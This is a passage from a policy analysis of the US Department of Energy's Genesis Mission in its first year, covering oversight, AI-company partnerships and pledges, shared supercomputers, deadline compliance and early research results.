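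The committee could evaluate at least part of the Mission. The Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* assigns it "periodic, independent reviews" of programmes that the Office of Science funds. But its duties are "solely advisory", so it cannot demand records or require DOE to follow its advice. Gil (2026) noted in a letter to the committee's chair, Persis Drell, that it advises the under secretary for science. Gil holds that post and also runs the Mission.

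In a separate letter of the same day, 26 March 2026, Gil (2026) asked the committee to form a subcommittee on the Mission to prepare a ten-year roadmap by July. The roadmap was to cover what the Platform should include, how to choose challenges and how to train a workforce. He did not ask whether the Mission was working, though he said further assignments would follow. The committee met the next day and gave an hour to a panel on the Mission and half an hour to public comments, according to the Office of Science Advisory Committee's *Agenda* (2026).

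The SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee presented its roadmap in July. Its vice chair was Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, and Mark Papermaster of the chip maker AMD worked on the fusion part. Google and AMD are partners in the Mission. Their expertise is valuable for planning, and Google DeepMind built AlphaFold2, the protein model used as an example in the roadmap. But having partners' employees on the subcommittee would be a serious weakness if Gil asked it to judge whether the partnerships were good value.

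### If a partner's staff obtain a restricted dataset

Suppose an AI company is helping a national laboratory train a model on reactor materials. Its engineers have permission to use an open dataset, but because of a misconfigured folder, they also copy an export-controlled one.

The order requires the Secretary to have access controls, but it does not require him to tell anyone when they fail. The annual report could mention a failure under the Platform's status or its partnerships, or could leave it out.

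Other rules would require a series of reports. The contractor that runs the laboratory would normally have to tell DOE, under the cybersecurity terms of its contract. DOE would report the incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's civilian cyber-defence body. If DOE judged the incident "major" by OMB's criteria, federal information security law would require it to notify Congress within seven days and describe the incident in a yearly report. An incident involving a single dataset on alloys might not meet those criteria, in which case Congress might never hear about it.

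The company's duty to report would depend largely on its agreement with the laboratory. If one of the engineers was a foreign national, giving that person the data could legally count as an export. But export-control law mostly encourages, rather than requires, companies to disclose their own violations.

The duties are stricter for some kinds of data. If the engineers had copied identifiable medical records of 100,000 people, OMB's criteria would make the breach a major incident. If they had obtained nuclear weapons secrets and DOE judged the loss significant, the department would have 30 days to notify the armed services committees. DOE's Office of Inspector General reports to Congress how many investigations it opens into public leaks of classified information. It opened none between October 2025 and March 2026, but that count would not include a classified file that stayed on a company's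 server.

The Department of Energy's Inspector General could investigate how the engineers got access. The office has examined access before, in *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026). The public might eventually see a short, anonymous summary, like the office's account of a Sandia employee who steered seven subcontracts to a company the employee co-owned.

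If another agency had supplied the dataset, the order would not require DOE to tell that agency about the breach. The agency would have to rely on other law or on any notice requirement it had negotiated when it agreed to share the data.

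## December 2025 to October 2026: how AI companies joined

Section 5(c) contains most of the order's rules on companies. It directs the Secretary to set up ways for agencies to work with outside partners that have "advanced AI, data, or computing capabilities or scientific domain expertise". The Federal Register text lists cooperative research and development agreements and user facility partnerships, and also allows "other appropriate arrangements". In the Mission's first year, the best-known AI companies joined mainly through these other arrangements: memoranda, a membership body, shared supercomputers and pledges of free computing.

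### The two forms the order names

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 and extended them to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and services. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner.

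Suppose Argonne and a battery company want to train a model that predicts how electrolytes break down. Argonne provides chemists and computer time, the company provides engineers and test data, and their agreement settles in advance who will own the results. The company can get an option to license exclusively, within an agreed field, inventions that Argonne's staff make during the project. The government keeps the right to use those inventions without paying. By law, laboratories must also prefer partners that will manufacture in the United States.

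A user facility agreement is simpler and lets an outsider use a DOE machine, such as an X-ray source or a supercomputer, for their own research. Under DOE's standard terms, users who will publish their results generally pay nothing for machine time, and reviewers rank competing proposals on scientific merit. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost.

Both forms suit a defined project, but they fit less well when a company offers a general-purpose model that thousands of laboratory employees would use every day for tasks nobody has listed in advance. Such an arrangement is closer to a software purchase, or to a gift if the company charges nothing.

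### Two tests and four sets of rules

Section 5(c) requires the Secretary to structure every partnership to "preserve the security of Federal research assets and maximize public benefit". Officials can check security against existing standards for classified and sensitive data, but they have no comparable standard for public benefit. For example, one company might offer a laboratory free use of its model for three years but want to keep any improvements that come out of the work, while a rival might charge a fee and let the laboratory publish everything. The order doesn't give the Secretary a way to rank the two offers.

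To make partnerships easier, the Secretary must also write four sets of rules:

- standard partnership agreements, including agreements on using data and sharing models
- policies on the ownership, licensing and commercial use of intellectual property, and on trade secrets
- data-access and cybersecurity rules for collaborators from outside the federal government
- procedures for vetting and authorising users.

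The intellectual property policy is probably the hardest to write, because it must cover "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". A federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law. If an AI agent chooses an alloy and a robot makes it, the laboratory's lawyers have to find a person who contributed enough to the idea to be named on the patent. Ownership of models is a separate problem. When a laboratory adapts a company's model using decades of federal data, the result combines a model the company owns with data that the government may own much of.

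Section 5(c) sets no deadline for the four sets of rules it calls for, although sections 3 and 4 give the Secretary dates for most of their tasks. Morrison Foerster advised clients in its note on the order that later DOE guidance would shape who was eligible, what data and computing they could use, and what compliance would involve. Companies joined without waiting for that guidance, and DOE announced its first partners 24 days after Trump signed the order. A department would normally need longer than that to write and clear the rules.

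### The memoranda of December 2025

On 18 December 2025, company representatives met Wright, Gil and Kratsios at the White House, and DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed memoranda of understanding. These memoranda record an intention to cooperate and are not contracts for services. The list in DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) includes four frontier model developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. It also includes XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions, and young companies that apply AI to laboratory science, such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI.

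According to DOE's announcement, each of these organisations had either answered a request for information or already had an active project with DOE or its laboratories. DOE did not hold a contest to choose them. A request for information is a public notice asking for ideas and expressions of interest, which agencies normally use to learn about a market before deciding what to fund or buy. Two such requests, one on AI models for science and one on AI for national security, stayed open until January 2026, so a company that had missed the first group could still put itself forward.

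FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reported that one signatory, Amazon Web Services, was already developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, while another, Radical AI, had no active project with the department. Radical AI's chief executive, Joseph Krause, said the company "went back and forth" with DOE to tailor its memorandum to its speciality, a laboratory in which robots test ideas that AI proposes. The 24 memoranda are therefore not all worded the same, and one company's description of its terms may not apply to another's.

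DOE's announcement named the signatories but did not reproduce the memoranda, so the companies' own accounts are the best guide to what they agreed. OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating activities that could lead to "potential follow-on agreements as specific projects take shape". OpenAI says these agreements would define each project's scope and how the parties would govern it. On this account, the memorandum by itself did not oblige OpenAI to deliver a model or DOE to use one.

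Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" with the potential to affect work at all 17 national laboratories, but its specific statements are more cautious. The company says it "seeks to provide" researchers with its model Claude and a team of engineers, who could build agents for DOE's most pressing problems and software that connects Claude to scientific instruments. It calls the next stage "potential future arrangements". Its firmest statements are about work it had already done, such as putting Claude into use at Lawrence Livermore and developing a classifier with the NNSA to detect nuclear risks.

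Neither company mentions a price. Besides sales, both say they hope to gain feedback from scientists. Anthropic plans to use what it learns at DOE to develop its tools, and OpenAI wants to know where its models fall short in real research. A fusion physicist who explains why a model's answer is wrong gives the developer expertise that few other customers could supply. The order calls for the Secretary to maximise public benefit, but neither account suggests that DOE put a value on this help when it agreed to the memoranda.

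Kratsios called the agreements "24 new research partnerships" that day. The phrase was a fair description of the agreements with Amazon and OpenAI, which had people working with the laboratories, but for companies with no project it was a prediction that research would follow.

### The Consortium and its agenda

Gil wanted more than a list of signatories, and in early February 2026 he told an industry conference that DOE needed "creative partnership mechanisms". The following week, on 9 February, the department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium (the Consortium). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as a single point of access to members and their resources. The Consortium is meant to match potential partners, publicise funding calls, help partners respond to them jointly, execute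 agreements and track project outcomes.

DOE chose TechWerx, an innovation hub managed by the North Carolina research institute RTI International, to run the Consortium. TechWerx works under a partnership intermediary agreement, which allows an outside body to act as a go-between for federal laboratories and those who want to work with them. Its usual clients are start-ups, small businesses and researchers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The arrangement means that newcomers do not have to approach 17 laboratories one by one. It also puts a private organisation between DOE and the companies, and that organisation helps both to make the agreements and to record their success.

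The launch announcement did not mention a membership fee, entry test or voting rule. On a web page listing the Mission's partners, the Department of Energy invites anyone interested in the Consortium to subscribe to its emails and respond to future funding calls, and gives organisations an address to write to. The invitation does not specify what a small company must sign or promise to become a member.

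The Consortium is supposed to do much of its technical work in four working groups. One covers building and testing AI models, one combining datasets and agreeing on standards for them, one supercomputers and cloud services, and one robotics and other automation. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*, their aims include making models reliable, settling rules for data governance and compliance, and letting members share data that stays on their own systems. RTI International expects teams for later project agreements to form through the groups.

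DOE calls the groups "member-driven", which suggests that members choose what to discuss. RTI calls them "facilitated working groups" and says the Consortium will lead them, which allows the organiser a larger role. In either case the groups can only recommend, and the Secretary keeps the formal power because section 5(c) makes him responsible for the agreements and the data rules.

Recommendations from such a group could still be very influential. DOE needs technical standards quickly, and the people who know most about validating frontier models work for the companies that sell them. If the model group proposed letting developers certify their own models against tests they choose, laboratory scientists in the group could object, since all 17 laboratories belong to the Consortium. But many of those scientists may be hoping for computing credits from the same companies. A three-person start-up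 is also less able than Nvidia to send someone to every meeting.

The public may not be able to observe RTI's working groups. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees that advise an agency to meet in public and have a balanced membership. DOE's scientific advisory committee is subject to the act, which is why outsiders could speak at its March meeting. But courts have read the act narrowly when a private contractor, rather than the agency, sets up and manages a panel, so the act might not cover RTI's groups. DOE could remove the doubt by voluntarily publishing the groups' agendas and recommendations.

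Companies joined the Consortium quickly, and universities joined only later. By 22 July 2026 it had 41 industry, non-profit and philanthropic members, alongside the 17 laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department was then "expanding engagement to academic institutions", although it had advertised the Consortium in February as a partnership with academia.

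DOE's undated list of 66 partner organisations is longer and more varied than the group that signed in December. It includes the critical minerals companies MP Materials and Phoenix Tailings, the electricity grid operator ISO New England, and the engine maker GE Aerospace. Such companies bring problems and industrial data to the Mission and would mostly be users of AI. They could balance the AI suppliers' influence over the working groups if they take part in the groups that matter to them.

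### Supercomputers on shared terms

Some companies had more substantial arrangements with DOE before the Mission existed. In October 2025, a month before the order, the department announced partnerships with AMD and Nvidia to install new supercomputers at its laboratories. AMD's partnership covers two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia is helping to build DOE's largest supercomputer for science at Argonne and supports seven new systems there and at Los Alamos. Section 3(c) of the order then required the Secretary to include computing resources "available through industry partners" among those the Mission could use, and to look for more such partnerships.

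Traditionally, a DOE laboratory that needs a supercomputer publishes its requirements, manufacturers bid, the government pays for the machine, and researchers compete for time on it. Lux follows a different model. When DOE announced the deal, a department official told Reuters that DOE would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital spending, and both sides would share the computing power. AMD described Lux and Discovery together as an investment of about $1 billion in private and public money, so taxpayers evidently paid part of the combined cost.

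This model lets DOE move faster, because it does not have to wait for Congress to fund the whole purchase. The companies get a site at Oak Ridge, which has what a large AI computer needs and many private developers struggle to find: a building with heavy-duty cooling, trained operators and a great deal of electricity. Any assessment of whether the government got a good deal would have to value the site and the power as well as the chips.

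The important terms are those that set how the machine is divided. Equal shares could mean that the company gets half the chips permanently, all of them on alternate weeks, or priority whenever a customer is waiting. Of these, only alternate weeks would suit a climate scientist who needs every processor for three days. On a government-owned machine, she would compete only with other projects that had passed review. A company can use its share for whatever it likes, within the contract and the site's security rules.

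The lack of competitive bidding is a further difficulty. Oak Ridge invited bids for Discovery in 2024, as laboratories usually do for a flagship machine. The federal rules on competitive tendering apply mainly to purchases, and DOE can argue that a machine provided by a company for shared use is not one. That argument may be legally sound, but without losing bids to compare, outsiders cannot see whether another supplier would have offered the laboratory more computing time for the same site. The public has to trust DOE's judgement of a deal negotiated with one group of companies. DOE did reach agreements with both AMD and Nvidia, which compete directly in AI chips, so no single manufacturer controls all the new machines.

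### The October pledges

The largest company contributions were pledges made in 2026. In July DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from Consortium members. The total, which DOE did not break down, combined computing credits, model access, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and "direct funding". On 8 October, at the Science: A New Golden Age Summit in Washington, the administration announced that eleven companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). It presented the commitments as part of a set of science initiatives (The White House, 2026, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century*).

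| Company | Pledge | Period, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | Five years |
| AMD | $500 million | |
| OpenAI | $200 million | |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Three years |
| Google | $150 million | |
| Six others combined | About $400 million | |

The figures for Anthropic and Google come from Constantin's *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (2026), and the length of Anthropic's commitment comes from its *Partnerships* page. Constantin credits all $2.4 billion to the five named companies, but their pledges add up to $2 billion. That leaves about $400 million for other donors, which fits Wilkinson's count of 11 donors in total.

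The money is spread over several years. Nvidia's $1 billion averages $200 million a year, and Anthropic's pledge is $50 million a year. The October total probably includes most of what companies had promised in July, because adding it to July's $800 million would give $3.2 billion, while Wilkinson put industry's commitments at $2.5 billion in November.

Cash appears to be a small part of the October pledges. Wilkinson and Constantin both describe them as tools and credits, and a scientist can spend the credits only on the donor's own products. Nvidia's pledge is harder to classify. It is meant to support university research, American quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, but Constantin notes that the company has not disclosed how it will divide the money. Cloud providers are among the main buyers of AI chips, so some of what Nvidia gives them could return to it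 as orders.

In July 2026, Google pledged $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model (Google Cloud, 2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Google commits USD $40 million to US Genesis Mission*, reports that this in-kind contribution covers one year of access for tens of thousands of users in operations and management as well as research. Some of the pledge will therefore support administrative work at the laboratories, which may be useful but is hard to count as a contribution to scientific discovery.

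A credit's value to scientists can differ from its cost to the company. If a company rents out a chip for $3 an hour and spends $1 an hour running it, a $30 million credit gives scientists 10 million hours at the list price. Honouring the credit costs the company about $10 million if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but the full $30 million in lost revenue if paying customers wanted the same hours. Nvidia values its commitments at $1 billion, and the announcements give no common method for comparing that figure with OpenAI's or Google's.

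A credit may also be hard to spend. Constantin points out that "credits are not capacity", since the donors sell the same machine time to customers who pay commercial rates. Citing Bloomberg, she adds that it was unclear how the companies would set computing aside for scientists. A laboratory with credits but no reservation might have to wait if demand surges in the week it plans to train a model. DOE could address this in the follow-on agreements by asking for guaranteed hours instead of dollar amounts.

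### Subsidy and dependence

One objection to these arrangements is that the Mission helps a few large suppliers more than they help it. The companies get expert feedback, sites for computers, thousands of new users and public credit for generosity. At the October summit, the heads of Nvidia and AMD, along with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, were to receive the National Medal of Science on the day their companies' pledges became public. The medals recognise careers, and the timing does not show that anyone traded medals for pledges. But a department that relies on donors may find it harder to criticise them.

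Dependence is the more serious part of the objection because it would outlast the free credits. A laboratory that spends a year building experiments around one company's model will have written software, trained staff and checked results for that model. When the credits expire, it can pay the list price or redo much of that work. Google has already described how its Gemini for Government service could become "an AI backbone for the DOE". Software companies have long used free trials this way, which is not improper, but the buyer should know the later price before accepting.

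DOE's funding rules also pushed research teams to work with companies. Wilkinson reported that large teams applying to a $293 million funding call had to include a private-sector partner, and that DOE encouraged small teams to find one. Companies took part in more of the first 278 team awards than universities, laboratories or non-profits did. The rule did not require any particular company, and many of those partners may be small. But a university group without industrial contacts was at a disadvantage, whatever the quality of its science.

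One of the department's two answers is that anyone can join, and the record partly supports this. DOE kept its requests for information open after the first memoranda, accepted a start-up with no previous project, and listed 66 partner organisations on an undated web page. Several partners compete directly, including four developers of frontier models in December, and the later list includes Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. A laboratory dissatisfied with one supplier can therefore turn to others. But the partners are not equal, since Nvidia and AMD account for $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion pledged in October.

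DOE also says that products made for the Mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that software developed for the Platform should run on different makers' chips and systems. A laboratory could then move a program from an Nvidia machine to an AMD one. If DOE enforces this, it would limit dependence on hardware companies, which include the biggest donors. Enforcement would take some effort, because programmers often get the best performance by writing for one manufacturer's chips. The promise takes up half a sentence in DOE's announcement of the memoranda, with no test that a product has to pass.

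Two AI models can run on the same computer and still respond differently to the same instructions, so a chemist who switches models has to check her results again. DOE could require teams to repeat a sample of their work on a second model before relying on the first. It could also keep models on its own machines, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's models on Venado. A laboratory would then not depend on a connection to the company's servers, but it would still need the company's permission to use the model and its help with updates.

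DOE has good reason to accept some dependence on the companies. IFP, which broadly favours the Mission, argues that the partnerships could teach the government how to apply AI effectively to research and agency operations. Developing its own frontier models would be very expensive for DOE, and its scientists would have weaker tools in the meantime. The sensible aim is to use the companies' models while making it easy to leave any one of them. As the parties have described them, the memoranda and pledges do little to ensure this, so DOE's agreements for particular projects have to do so.

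### When a partner fell out with the government

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that a laboratory can lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to price or quality. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its models in weapons without human involvement or for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Trump responded by directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain (Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026)).

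The directive covered DOE, where Anthropic was a partner in the Mission. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Agencies had six months to phase out the technology. A team at Livermore that had begun to rely on Claude would have had until late August to find a replacement, even if the model was working well and the dispute involved a different department. The December memorandum offered little protection because it was only a statement of intent and the president can direct how agencies use their contracts.

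The White House then took the lead in improving relations with Anthropic, but by June a new clash had led to the company's models going offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In October Anthropic was among the donors at the science summit. On 27 October it announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, to offer public bodies a 40% discount on Claude.

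Anthropic was therefore contributing to the Mission again by the autumn, or had never entirely stopped. The Department of Energy's list of 66 partner organisations includes OpenAI, Google, xAI and every other signatory of the December memoranda, but not Anthropic. The department gives no reason for the omission. The list may date from the months when agencies were under orders to drop the company, or someone may have left Anthropic off by mistake.

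## January to November 2026: deadlines and results

DOE showed a first version of the Platform in July, meeting the order's most visible deadline a month early. Outsiders can confirm much less about the other tasks.

### Checking the deadlines

Wright had until 23 January to send the president's science adviser (APST) a list of at least 20 research challenges. The Department of Energy published *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) on 12 February, 20 days after the deadline. Wright may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to submit the list, not publish it. His submission date is not public.

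If Wright submitted his list on time, the expanded list that Michael Kratsios, the APST, had to coordinate was due no later than 22 February. It appeared five months after that date, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The White House, not DOE, was responsible for this deadline and probably missed it. The think tank IFP, writing after DOE's spring funding call had closed, described challenges linked to data from NASA and the National Science Foundation as still under consideration. Kratsios could still have finished the list earlier and held it back for the Mission's summit on 22 July.

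The best evidence on computing and data is the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides that DOE showed its scientific advisory committee on 27 March. The slides list 17 computing, data and experimental facilities as initial partners in the Platform and include a timeline of DOE supercomputers up to 2033. DOE had therefore identified at least its main computing resources by 27 March, though the deadline for doing so was 22 February.

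The plan for adding outside datasets was due on 24 March, and the order required it to include cybersecurity measures. In February, Gil said that his teams were on track for their deadlines and were already using AI to attack their own systems to find weaknesses (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). But three days after the deadline, the slides described an expert group still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. This plan may be separate from the one due in March, since the order's clause on vetting users has no deadline.

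DOE also had to review the government's robotic laboratories by 22 July. In October it committed $30 million over three years to the four robotics projects it had chosen, according to DOE's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Officials probably needed some survey of existing facilities to choose those projects, but the awards do not prove that they completed the review. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes the demonstration of the Platform, the last of the early tasks.

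| Deadline in 2026 | What was due | What is publicly known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | At least 20 challenges, sent to the APST | DOE published 26 on 12 February; submission date not public | Department of Energy |
| 22 February at the latest, if the first list was on time | Expanded list of challenges, coordinated by the APST | Announced on 22 July; probably late | White House; IFP |
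| 22 February | Available computing, storage and networking resources | Partial: slides of 27 March list facilities and supercomputers | Department of Energy |
| 24 March | First data and model assets | **No public evidence** of a completed list | None |
| 24 March | Plan for adding datasets | **No public evidence** of a completed plan; a security and vetting plan was unfinished on 27 March | Department of Energy |
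| 22 July | Review of robotic laboratories and production facilities | **No public evidence** of a completed review; four related projects funded in October | Department of Energy |
| 21 August | Demonstration of a first working version of the Platform | Video demonstration on 22 July | FedScoop |
| 24 November | First annual report to the president | **No public evidence** that it was submitted or published | None |

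### From 26 challenges to 33

Most of the 26 challenges grew out of research already under way at the national laboratories, according to IFP. For example, the nuclear energy challenge builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work with digital twins, computer models that imitate a real machine or process closely enough to test changes on. DOE's March slides list ten projects under the heading "Work Has Already Started". Drawing on existing research helped the department produce its list of challenges within weeks, but it also means some of the Mission's early results will come from work that predates it.

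Some of the challenges have numerical targets. DOE wants AI to help grid operators make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%. In the nuclear challenge, DOE aims to halve the time needed to deliver reactors and cut operating costs by more than 50%. IFP found that other challenges lacked such targets, or that DOE had buried them in the text.

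Gil told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that he looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as its developers make it larger and train it on more data. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, reports that Brookhaven researchers presented a model for nuclear and particle physics that fitted this pattern. Their study used 300 petabytes of collision data from one of the laboratory's accelerators. Gil acknowledged that other problems lack suitable data or need AI methods that do not yet exist.

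The March slides show that DOE's $293 million funding call covered 17 challenges and four technical needs that cut across them, such as cybersecurity for AI-driven research. DOE described these together as "21 challenges," which slightly overstates the number. The NNSA planned to fund the security-focused challenges separately.

The July expansion took the Mission well beyond DOE's usual subjects. New topics included the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer and NASA's archive of more than 150 petabytes of space data. In one of the health challenges, the Department of Veterans Affairs is to use patients' records, genetic data and DOE's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. That project will test how well the order's division of responsibility for agency data works. In another challenge, the Pentagon and the NNSA are to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing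 and certification of components for conventional and nuclear weapons.

By November there were 33 challenges. IFP had wanted DOE to pick a handful of priorities with measurable outcomes, so that Congress could judge them. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. Even if section 4(b) called for an expanded list, as the White House could argue, DOE could still concentrate its money and computers on a few of the problems.

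### The Platform on video

In December 2025, DOE announced $320 million for projects to begin building the Platform. Two programmes supply most of the Platform's parts. The American Science Cloud connects the laboratories' computers and data, and handles logins and computing allocations. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, which is separate from the companies' Consortium, writes reusable software for preparing data, evaluating models and running agents.

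At the July summit in Washington, DOE showed the Platform in a pre-recorded video, after what FedScoop called "several delays and false starts". Some in the audience were disappointed that it was not live. Jens Dilling, director of the Thomas Jefferson laboratory in Virginia, called the system very impressive. He was seeing it for the first time, though many of his staff had built parts of it.

The video showed how a materials scientist at a small college might use the system. She would log in with her college account and choose a commercial or scientific model through a "Model Access Gateway". The gateway would give her a key, a code that lets her software call the model, so her college would not have to buy access first. She could then open a dataset from a national laboratory, pass a calculation to an agent that runs simulations, and connect her own tools.

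The shared login may prove the most useful part. Georgia Tourassi, who leads computing research at Oak Ridge, told FedScoop that it had been both a technical and an administrative problem. Each laboratory presumably has to accept another institution's verification of a user's identity. This saves researchers from applying for a separate account at each laboratory, but a stolen password could give access to more systems than before.

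On a generous reading, the video met the order's requirement 30 days early, because Section 3(f) required the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability for at least one challenge. FedScoop's account describes general tools and does not name a challenge that the Platform had helped to solve. The video also could not show how the Platform would perform with hundreds of teams using it at once. DOE promised access to the 278 teams it selected that day, which would be a better test. Johney Green, director of the Savannah River laboratory, said he looked forward to using the Platform "as it emerges".

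Four months later, in November, Gil told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" remained to make existing datasets ready for AI. A laboratory may have decades of measurements in different formats, without the notes on instruments and conditions that model developers would need to interpret them.

DOE has also begun to develop foundation models, which the order also requires. By September it had launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, and it is building the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee. The models will be "open-weight", meaning that outsiders can download and run them. The lack of an official to approve releases is more serious for these models because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

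### Lux and the first research results

The most easily verified result of the first year is Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) that AMD and DOE paid for together. Lux was still being installed in the summer, when ORNL expected to complete it by the end of the year. On 16 November ORNL announced that Lux had entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Machines must run a standard calculation to be ranked, so the listing is good evidence that Lux works, but it does not show how much research scientists have done on it.

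Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes Lux as a "modest" system of about 10,000 AI chips. He says the Mission "branded" Lux and two machines at Argonne. "Branded" is a fair word for Lux, because DOE and AMD had announced it a month before Trump signed the order and would probably have built it anyway. The Mission may have helped them finish it sooner.

Scientific results are harder to assess. In a Department of Energy newsletter in early September, Gil reported that researchers at the SLAC laboratory had made their digital twin more than a million times faster at predicting the behaviour of their accelerator. This lets them adjust the X-ray beam for different experiments much more quickly. At Brookhaven, AI had helped scientists find two biological molecules that capture terbium, a rare-earth element.

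The terbium molecules are the sort of "measurable scientific advance" that the Secretary is to report under section 6. Gil's larger claim, that the approach could "potentially" replace more than 500 chemical steps with fewer than five, is still a hope. Neither example shows how much the Mission contributed, since both laboratories had long-running programmes in these fields.

### More agencies, and Japan

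Officials and reporters have given different counts of the agencies taking part. In July the White House said "more than 15", while FedScoop's *The Energy Department recruits NASA, DOD and others* (2026) said 20. In November Wilkinson wrote "around 15", and the Department of Energy said 20.

Much of the difference probably comes from rounding and from what counts as an agency. The challenges in the White House announcement involve 12 departments and independent agencies. Counting the NNSA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health separately from their parent departments brings the total to 15. Parts of departments do join separately, and GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* lists the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate as a recent arrival. Twenty is the best figure because it is DOE's latest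 count and is consistent with "more than 15".

Most or all of the $5 billion that these agencies committed in July is probably not new money. The White House did not call it new and did not break it down by agency or year. It said that the agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, but not whether the total includes the value of the datasets and facilities. Agencies can spend only what Congress has given them, so they may have counted research they already planned to fund. DOE had done something similar with its own early spending, most of which came from regular appropriations, and Lockwood concluded that the $293 million funding call was not new investment.

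Redirected money can still change what scientists do if an agency moves it from one kind of research to another or opens its data to outsiders. An auditor would need each agency's list of contributions and its spending plans from before July to measure that effect.

The Mission gained a foreign partner in the first week of June, when DOE and Japan agreed on what Axios called a $1 billion information-sharing partnership. Section 5(d) of the order provides for international work, but it assigns the APST to identify opportunities, working through the National Science and Technology Council. DOE made this agreement, and it is unclear how involved Kratsios's office was. The $1 billion figure also does not show what each government will pay for.

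ORAU, a consortium of universities, listed a 15-minute onstage conversation with Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada, on its agenda for the July summit. The order has no separate security rules for foreign partners, so Japanese researchers would presumably come under the general rules for outside collaborators in section 5(c)(iii).

### The missing report and the anniversary fact sheet

It is unclear from public sources whether Wright sent the first annual report to the president by the 24 November deadline, and no published version appears to exist. The order does not require him to publish the report or announce that he has sent it, so he may well have submitted it on time without a public record. DOE issued its anniversary fact sheet that day, but this is a publicity document and does not replace the report.

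The table compares the six subjects that section 6 requires with the fact sheet's opening summary of the year and its examples of research projects.

| Subject required in the annual report | What the fact sheet offers | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| The Platform's status and capabilities | Lux is in operation; no figures on use of the Platform | Evidence for Lux only |
| Integration of laboratories and other partners | 20 agencies and 33 challenges | Activity counts |
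| Users, students and training | Names the workforce as one of three "pillars" | No figures |
| Research efforts and outcomes | 297 projects at 369 institutions | Activity counts |
| Public-private partnerships | $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing | Amount pledged, no outcomes |
| Needs for new authority or agency support | Nothing | Not covered |

The fact sheet's research examples are plans, and its largest numbers describe work that has barely begun. GridFM 2.0, which Brookhaven leads, is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid within 24 hours, and a nuclear project with 32 partners is meant to apply AI from plant design to operation. The lack of results is reasonable because the projects were only a few months old.

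DOE could have supported some of the subjects better with material it already had. Under research outcomes, the terbium molecules would have been a stronger entry than a count of projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes a programme that will place students at national laboratories and with companies. DOE could cite the fellowship under training, but it launched only in October and had no results to report.

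### Outside reviews

Neither the Government Accountability Office nor the Department of Energy's (DOE) Inspector General appears to have published a review of the Mission by early December 2026. The closest auditor's report is the Inspector General's December 2025 review of DOE's management as a whole. In it, the Inspector General called for better AI governance and warned that recent changes in the federal workforce could leave DOE short of people with scientific and technical skills. The report identifies risks to the Mission but came too early to assess its performance.

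In the most detailed outside critique, IFP asked for fewer challenges and urged DOE to decide whether to prioritise solving them or building a platform for scientists in general, because doing both would be "a big lift" without more resources. DOE seems to have chosen both, since the tools in the July video would suit almost any field and the government lengthened the list of challenges the same day. That may work if the shared tools save each team time, but a team that needs specialised software for fusion or nuclear clean-up will have to compete for the same engineers.

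### What would count as doubling

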